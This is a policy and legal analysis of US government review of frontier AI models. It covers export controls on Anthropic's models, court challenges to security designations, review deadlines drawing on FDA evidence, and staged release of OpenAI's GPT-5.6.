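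When the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews a foreign purchase of an American business, the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat but has no vote on whether to allow the purchase. Analysts therefore have less reason to shape their findings to fit a decision they favour. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, gives the NSA a part in both the analysis and the decision.

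### Evidence the applicant may not see

If Commerce intends to refuse an ordinary export licence, its rules require it to tell the applicant in writing. The notice gives the legal basis for refusal and any changes that might lead to approval. It also gives the specific reasons, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond.

The leading case on how much the government must disclose is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. CFIUS objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still consider whether the procedure was fair. It ruled that due process entitled Ralls to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that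 evidence, but not to the classified evidence. The case went back to a lower court, and the two sides settled in 2015.

If a court applied *Ralls* to the June order, Commerce would have to show Anthropic any unclassified report it relied on. Ralls already owned the wind farms when the government intervened, and Anthropic was similarly already selling access to both models. A developer waiting for permission to launch a new model would find it harder to show that the government had taken something from it, as would its customers.

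### What the export statute keeps out of court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks supporting evidence. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this review in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but courts can still hear some challenges.

| Claim against an export order | Can a court hear it? | Main obstacle |
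|---|---|---|
| The evidence was weak or the reasoning arbitrary | No, under the 1946 act | Congress excluded it |
| Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute | Yes | The violation must be plain |
| Commerce gave no notice or chance to respond | Yes | An emergency can justify acting first |
| Officials were punishing the company for its speech | Yes | Proving their motive |
| The order itself restricts speech | Yes | Showing that weights or answers count as speech |

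The D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022) that courts can still hear the second kind of claim, but it rejected FedEx's. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football. They succeed only if an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and broken a specific prohibition.

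The four House members who questioned Lutnick in June pointed to a possible claim of this kind. If Commerce skipped the interagency process and public notice they asked about, a developer could argue that the department broke a clear command. Commerce would answer that its regulation on military-intelligence uses gave it separate authority.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) may help developers challenge how Commerce interprets export control law. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's view. If the ruling applies to export controls, a judge could decide independently whether remote access to a model is an export. But the Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act of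 1946, from which export controls are exempt. Commerce can argue that the ruling therefore doesn't apply, and a developer can reply that the Court also relied on judges' much older duty to interpret the law.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought these questions to court on 23 June 2026 in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claims the order exceeded the export statute, among other laws. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

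Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled by early December. The government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer is *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that taking a man off the No Fly List didn't end his lawsuit, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Lutnick explicitly kept the right to reimpose the controls.

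### How thin a record may be

Courts have said more about weak evidence in challenges to the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies. The 1946 act does cover those lists. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi, relying mainly on its investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence too weak and blocked the listing in March. In May he also blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, and the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi. President Biden's revised investment ban in June left out both companies. The two rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed their reasoning.

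Congress had meanwhile created a new list with a broader definition, which includes companies that contribute to China's defence industry by sharing technology with it. The Pentagon won the first court rulings on this list. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that a judge upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors. He relied partly on an article that the Pentagon had added to the record three weeks after Hesai asked for judgment.

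The government did worse in August 2026, in three cases.

- On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. The ruling is preliminary.
- On 14 August, the D.C. Circuit reversed part of a ruling against the drone maker DJI because, as Briseño (2026), in *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*, reports, the Pentagon had given no public rationale for part of its decision. McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, adds that DJI lost its three other arguments, including one about due process, and stays on the list.
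- On 18 August, the same court held that the Pentagon had denied Hesai due process. According to Clough (2026), in *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*, it also left Hesai's listing in effect.

The DJI ruling matters most for secret evidence. The tabloid site RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The lower court had upheld the finding on other evidence, without reading the classified version. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because judges may not invent reasons for an agency, so a court has to know the agency's reason even when it keeps that reason secret from the applicant.

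### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how differently judges can treat the same evidence. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court.

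In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum. Its main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a military operation, but the government did not dispute in court that the company has no access to its models once the Pentagon has installed them. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked first.

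Lin also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to an intelligence official. The day after the designation became final, he told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that the Pentagon had violated the statute, due process and Anthropic's freedom of speech.

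On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. The statute before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the other covers "any person" who may "manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without bad intent.

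The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording doesn't explain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received notice on 4 March but not the determination itself until 19 March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority excused the lack of earlier process because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

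On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The petition was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The designation in that case remains in force. Lin's ruling permanently enjoins the other designation, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in California.

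If Anthropic had challenged the June export order in the same way, the export statute would have barred the argument, successful before Judge Lin, that the decision was arbitrary. Anthropic could still have brought its due process and free speech claims.

### Code as speech

A developer could also argue that computer code is speech, so the government may not stop the developer from publishing a model. Two 1990s cases about encryption exports support this argument, but less firmly than its supporters sometimes suggest.

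Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held 2–1 that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that there was no deadline for a decision once it reached the president, and that courts could not properly review a refusal. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. The government then relaxed its rules, and a district court dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the new ones.

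In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That holding still stands in the circuit. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the trial court because the government had just changed the rules. It said the government could restrict code because of what it does, but must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural".

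Model weights are a harder case because people can't read them as programmers read source code. Researchers do study weights, so publishing them communicates something, but most people download them to run the model. A model's answers look more like speech. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies. Even if a court accepted that weights were speech, a reviewer with good evidence that a particular model could help attackers might satisfy the test in *Junger*.

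### British courts and arms exports

British judges look closely at whether ministers asked the right questions and rarely reject their answers. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged British arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal held that ministers had acted unlawfully because they hadn't tried to decide whether past Saudi strikes broke humanitarian law. It told them to reconsider but didn't say what to conclude. In July 2020 ministers found that any violations were "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

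Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption for F-35 parts that could reach Israel. The High Court dismissed the case in June 2025. The government considered the F-35 programme vital to international security, and the judges said the decision to exempt the parts belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal that November.

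The 2019 ruling was possible because Britain had published criteria for what ministers should consider. If Commerce published a rule requiring it to compare a model with others already available, a court could check whether Commerce had done so. Without such a rule, even a court that reviews procedure strictly has little to enforce.

### Arguments for and against deference

One argument for deference is that judges don't know how to rate a cyberattack, and a public hearing could teach attackers how a bypass works. Judges are also slow, and they face no election if their ruling leads to a disaster. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation during a war, weighing the military's needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United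 States Department of War*. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. But he accepts that the government can't end judicial review just by invoking "national security".

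These arguments are strongest when officials have to predict an adversary's behaviour or decide how much risk to accept. They are weaker for facts that the developer can check. The Pentagon's experts were wrong about Anthropic's access to its own models, and neither secrecy nor military expertise justified not asking the company. The need for speed can justify acting before a hearing, but not refusing one afterwards. Accountability to voters is also a weaker argument for deference when the public can't see the reasons for a decision.

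Critics also worry that officials will use security powers against companies they dislike. According to MeriTalk, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that a contractor could now have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar argument for a rehearing. Just Security noted that the June export order led to similar speculation because Commerce didn't explain why it had restricted only Anthropic's models.

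The evidence of favouritism is much stronger for the Pentagon's designation than for the export order. Lin had the government's emails and public statements, but no comparable evidence of Commerce's reasons is public. Commerce also lifted its controls within weeks, which fits poorly with a plan to ruin Anthropic. But it got commitments from the company in return, so it may still have been trying to apply pressure.

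### Written reasons, cleared lawyers and independent appeals

De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind a restriction, with only narrow redactions, and a specified way to get the restriction lifted. Such an explanation would have exposed the Pentagon's technical mistake within days.

However, reviewers can easily satisfy a duty to give reasons with empty phrases. The law at issue in the case before Lin required the Pentagon to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but the Pentagon sent congressional committees six identical notices that discussed no milder measures. A better rule would make reviewers answer specific questions, including what the model adds to tools already available and why they are treating it differently from similar models. Having to answer the second question would make favouritism harder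 to hide. De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on the models it reviews, how long it takes and what it decides. Because there are only a few frontier developers, such figures might show little unless the government also named the companies.

Officials could further reduce the risk of bias by barring anyone who negotiates with a company from assessing it. This costs almost nothing, and the Pentagon's regulations already favored this separation.

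Security-cleared lawyers can partly make up for a party's inability to see secret evidence. In British cases, a "special advocate" can read the secret material and challenge it for the excluded party, but generally can't discuss it with that party afterwards. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the US Treasury should have considered providing an unclassified summary or giving a cleared lawyer access. In an AI case, the lawyer would also need cleared engineers, because the dispute may depend on whether some attack code works. The largest developers may already have such engineers, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A small developer would need the government to pay for independent experts.

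An appeal protects a developer only if someone independent hears it in time. De Mooy wants appeals to go to another government authority and says that export controls already offer such rights, but Commerce's ordinary appeals go to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. To grant an appeal from Anthropic in June, that official, Jeffrey Kessler, would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick. Another department could correct a technical error more freely, but its head also serves the president and might not resist a decision the White House wanted.

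A court is more independent but slower. Anthropic waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction in California and 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's decision, even on an expedited schedule. The June controls lasted 18 days. Congress could let a judge suspend an order within days if the government showed no evidence of urgent danger, and leave the full review for later. Congress already lets the D.C. Circuit review supply-chain orders using a record that can include secret evidence. It could allow the same kind of review for export orders against AI models, which can cut off far more customers.

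## Deadlines, staged release and reopening a decision

OpenAI launched three frontier models between July and November 2026, so a model may be out of date by the time a court corrects a mistaken refusal. Developers therefore depend heavily on how long the review may take, and on whether they can release part of a model or an updated version without starting the review again.

### How a review clock works

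Developers and reviewers can both exploit a review deadline, depending on when the review period starts. If it starts with the developer's first submission, the developer can file an incomplete application and wait for the time to run out. If it starts only when the reviewer declares the application complete, the reviewer can delay it by repeatedly asking for more information. The FDA limits this problem by giving itself 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review.

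Most review periods pause while the reviewer waits for information. Suppose a 30-day review starts on 1 March, and ten days later the reviewer asks for missing test records that the developer takes 12 days to find. The review then ends on 12 April instead of 31 March. The extension is fair if the developer left the records out, but a reviewer who wants more time could also send a pointless question on day 29. Requiring reviewers to ask their main questions in the first ten days would make this harder.

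The rules must also specify who can extend the review and on what grounds. De Mooy points out that Executive Order 14409 leaves the grounds for an extension undefined. If the reviewer hasn't decided by the deadline, the law can treat the application as approved or refused, or pass the decision to someone more senior.

| Review | Time limit | What stops or restarts the clock | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
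| US export licence | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president | Checks on foreign buyers, foreign governments' assurances, or the applicant's consent | The exporter still has no licence |
| Foreign investment in the US | 45 days, then 45 more for an investigation, up to 15 in exceptional cases and 15 for the president | The companies withdraw and refile | The deal can go ahead unless the president blocks it |
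| New US drug | A goal of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Major new data adds three months | The company still can't sell the drug |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Not stated | Not stated |

Actual processing times can differ greatly from these limits. Commerce took an average of 38 days per export application in the 2023 fiscal year, but in August 2025 an unnamed official told reporters that the backlog was the longest in more than three decades. If the department misses the 90-day limit in Executive Order 12981, the exporter still needs the licence, so the limit doesn't help much in that case.

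In foreign-investment reviews, companies withdrew and refiled about 18% of the full notices they submitted in 2023. They do this voluntarily, but often because the alternative is a recommendation that the president block the deal. Refiling starts a new review, so a process with a legal maximum of 120 days can take 240.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The average stayed above the goal partly because an application can go through several rounds of review, each with its own deadline.

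Executive Order 14409 has the least developed timetable of the four. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days count back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so a developer that gives the agencies its model ten days before that date seems to leave them only ten days. Fenwick's law firm commentary *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public launch usually comes after the partner phase. The order sets no limit on that phase.

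### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Short deadlines may lead reviewers to make worse decisions. The best-known evidence is a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Carpenter, a political scientist, later examined the idea of an "FDA for AI".

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of the approval times of all new types of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. The study found that after the deadlines began, approvals started to bunch in the last weeks before each one.

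The researchers then compared the safety records of drugs approved in the final two months with those of other drugs. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The painkiller Vioxx was one of the late approvals, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

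These estimates are imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. CTV News reported that the FDA challenged the findings with its own statistics. Agency staff also questioned the study's data in a letter to the journal.

According to Relias Media, drugs that missed the deadline had fewer problems than those approved just before it. The difficulty of the drugs is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the results. Difficult drugs may take up all the available review time and might cause more problems however long the review took, but if that explained everything, the drugs that took longest should have done worst.

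Later studies support the original finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Carpenter led both studies, so the second was not a fully independent check. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), by a different team, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Those drugs were linked to more hospitalisations and deaths. Abolishing official deadlines would therefore not stop reviewers from rushing.

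A faster process doesn't have to be less safe. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) discusses newer research on the FDA's programme for "breakthrough" drugs, in which officials give companies early advice on trial design. The programme shortened late-stage development by about 23%, and the researchers found no sign that the drugs were less safe. According to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 researchers wanted the FDA to rely more on added staff and less on deadlines.

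*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a Cato Institute paper by Cohen and her co-authors, proposes a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved during busy periods get a second review before the final go-ahead. Reviewers of AI models could also adopt this, with a second team re-examining approvals made in the last few days before a deadline while only selected customers have access to the model.

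### How long a test is worth waiting for

A reviewer should wait for a test only if the result could prevent more harm than the delay causes. In the earlier illustration, where a disaster would cost $100 billion and refusing a safe model would lose $2 billion in benefits, the cut-off for refusal is a disaster probability of just under 2%. Without further evidence, the reviewer should therefore approve a model with a 1% chance of causing the disaster, accepting an expected loss of $1 billion.

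Now suppose she can run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A flagged model has about a 14% chance of being dangerous, so she refuses it. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance, so she approves it. The remaining expected loss comes from her mistakes:

- She approves a dangerous model that passed: 1% × 20% × $100 billion = $200 million.
- She refuses a safe model that the test flagged: 99% × 5% × $2 billion = $99 million.

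The test reduces the expected loss from $1 billion to about $0.3 billion, so it is worth about $700 million. If each day of delay costs $20 million, she should be willing to wait up to 35 days for the result. A ten-day test would cost $200 million in delay and leave society about $500 million better off.

Changing one assumption at a time can change the answer dramatically.

| Change to the example | Longest worthwhile wait |
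|---|---|
| No change | 35 days |
| Delay costs $50 million a day | 14 days |
| Attackers could do half the damage with another model anyway | 15 days |
| The test catches 50% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones | 15 days |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones | About 5 hours |
| The model has only a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster | No wait |
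| The model has already passed one such test, and the reviewer wants a second, independent one | 3 or 4 days |

In the 0.1% case, even a flagged model has only about a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. The reviewer would approve the model whatever the result, so waiting for the test achieves nothing.

Competition can shorten the wait, because each day of delay costs more when customers may move to a rival. President Trump gave this argument heavy weight when he rejected the draft of Executive Order 14409 with a 90-day review, worrying that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", as The Next Web reports. But revenue that moves from one American company to another is not a loss to the country, so officials should not simply accept the developer's estimate of what a delay costs.

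Defenders' need for the model can justify a shorter or longer wait before release, depending on whether they can use it during the review. A hospital that can't use the model to find holes in its software stays vulnerable for longer. If officials give defenders early access, the defenders can repair some holes before attackers get the model, and the delay costs less. For example, if early access provided 30% of the model's benefits, the daily cost of delay would fall from $20 million to $14 million, and the longest worthwhile wait would rise to 50 days.

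### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. The series had three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. At the officials' request, it released the models first to "a small group of trusted partners". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group had around 20 organisations, whose names OpenAI didn't disclose.

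Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's post says only that it told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, but it also describes the customers as government-approved. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the government approved access customer by customer.

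The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Mitchell's source. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on 9 July, after a 13-day wait for the public.

Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete attack without human help. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. It also acknowledged that tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

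OpenAI objected to government control of access becoming "the long-term default". It argued that the process withholds the best tools from people who need them, including businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the quickest route to a wide release. OpenAI could consistently favour a phased release while wanting to choose the phases and customers itself.

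The case for delaying Terra was weaker. OpenAI described it as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so the delay would have prevented little harm under the incremental-risk theory. Officials could answer that all three models improved on a test of cyber skills when OpenAI gave them more time to reason. Officials have not publicly explained why the preview covered the cheaper models.

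A White House official denied to Mitchell that the government had cleared the launch, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, replies that OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models offline. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, argued that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

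The 13 days were shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, but they came after the partners had received the model. The order's time limit covers only the period before partners receive a model, so even under a strict reading, OpenAI could not have used it to determine when its public launch could go ahead.

### Who gets early access

A bank that gets a model two weeks before its competitors can repair its software and build products with the model before they do. The stated purpose of partners' access under Executive Order 14409 is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under a separate provision, CISA is to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But without published criteria, a rural hospital can't tell whether it qualifies.

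The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other's. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it because the list and the criteria are both secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on an organisation's function. It also recommends that non-profit research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards used to classify models, because the NSA Director currently both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. These centres don't depend on developers for money, but the paper acknowledges that another assessor would add time.

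Useful criteria would cover how many people depend on an applicant's software, whether the applicant can fix the flaws it finds, and whether it can prevent others from gaining access to the model. A browser maker would score well on the first two, but a consulting firm that only wants to advise clients about the model would not. Publishing the criteria would reveal little to an attacker, and the government could still keep partners' names secret if it had a good reason.

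### Release in stages and with conditions

In a staged release, each group of users should give the reviewer information she needs before she approves release to the next group. OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview partly to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Twenty vetted partners can answer that question well, but few of them will try to misuse the model, so the reviewer still needs skilled testers to attack the safeguards before the public launch.

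The length of each stage should depend on its purpose. Google's security researchers usually give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Thirteen days would let partners find many flaws but, by that standard, would not be enough to fix them all.

Developers can stage the release of weights too. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four increasingly large versions over nine months, watching for misuse between releases. It could have withheld the larger versions if it had seen serious harm, but it could not have recalled the smaller ones. Developers of a dangerous model should therefore publish its weights last, after a period of remote access.

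A reviewer can also approve a model with conditions, such as a limit on who may use its hacking capabilities or a duty to report misuse within days. Drug regulation shows why each condition needs a date and a consequence. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker complete another trial. The trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress has since let the FDA require companies to start such trials before approval and made withdrawal faster.

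Approval for an AI model could allow 1,000 organisations to use the model and expire after 60 days unless the developer has submitted its misuse records. Officials would then have to decide whether to renew the approval, rather than build a case for stopping a product that millions of people already use.

### Emergency orders that expire

For a similar reason, an emergency order should expire. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause. Lutnick's June order to Anthropic applied "until further notice", so the company had to persuade Commerce to end it.

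The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models if Congress also requires disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the order. An expiry date alone would be weak protection, because officials could reissue the same order as soon as it expired. Congress could prevent this by requiring new evidence or a judge's approval for each renewal.

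### Small updates and reasons to reopen

Developers change their models often. If every change required a 30-day review, a developer that updated its model once a month would be under review almost all year, and it might delay fixing its safeguards. But an unlimited exemption for updates would let a model become much more capable without another review.

Medical-device law offers a compromise. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to agree on planned changes with the FDA in advance. A company whose software reads X-rays, for example, can describe how it will retrain the software, which tests it will repeat and what results it must achieve. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

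An AI developer could agree on a similar plan with the reviewer, but the reviewer should compare each update with the last version she fully reviewed. Suppose the plan allows a model's score on a hacking test to rise by up to 10%. Five updates that each raise the score by 4% would raise it by about 22% in total, yet each would be within the limit if the reviewer compared it only with the previous version.

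Events outside the plan can also justify reopening a decision, and some of them favour the developer.

| What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The developer strengthened the safeguards and left the model unchanged | Notice to the reviewer and a check that legitimate requests still work |
| A new tool or further training raised the model's dangerous abilities above the agreed limit | New review of those abilities |
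| Someone found a broad, repeatable bypass | Temporary limits on the affected skills and new safeguard tests |
| The developer gave false or incomplete information | New review of every finding that relied on it |
| A thief copied the weights | Review of what the model can do without its safeguards |
| An equally capable open-weight model became available | Review of whether the restrictions still prevent any harm |

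The reviewer should reopen only the part of the decision that the new evidence affects. If someone bypasses the model's safeguards and gets it to help with hacking, the reviewer has no reason to repeat the biology tests unless the same technique works there too. Once a developer has published the weights, reopening the decision can affect only future versions of the model and any service the developer still runs.

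### When the time runs out

De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when its review period ends. This would give the government a reason to hire enough testers and would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. Anthropic's draft bill would give developers similar protection without a review deadline, because a model would stay available unless a federal judge suspended it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the bill would also bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model.

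By contrast, Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would require independent auditors to verify a developer's safeguards before the developer released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. An unfinished audit would keep the model off the market. This would protect the public when testers are overworked or the developer is slow to cooperate, but an understaffed auditor could also hold up a safe model.

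If a reviewer finishes 90% of reviews on time, releasing models by default when the deadline passes lets one in ten through without a completed review. These will often be the hardest models to assess, so they may well be riskier than average. Refusal by default blocks the same models, and no official has to sign a refusal that a court could examine. It doesn't remove the pressure to hurry either. The FDA never approves a drug automatically when it misses a deadline, yet its approvals still clustered just before the deadlines.

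What happens when the FDA hasn't acted on an application depends on how many people a mistake could harm. A company can usually begin testing a new drug on volunteers 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug to the public until the agency approves it.

A government could divide AI releases in a similar way. Once the review deadline passed, a developer that had submitted a complete file could open remote access to a limited group, and later to the public if no serious problem had appeared. The weights of a model with dangerous capabilities would stay unpublished until the reviewer made a decision. To prevent indefinite delay, the law could allow the reviewer one 30-day extension. After that, a named senior official would have to either approve publication or sign a refusal that gave reasons and that the developer could challenge.
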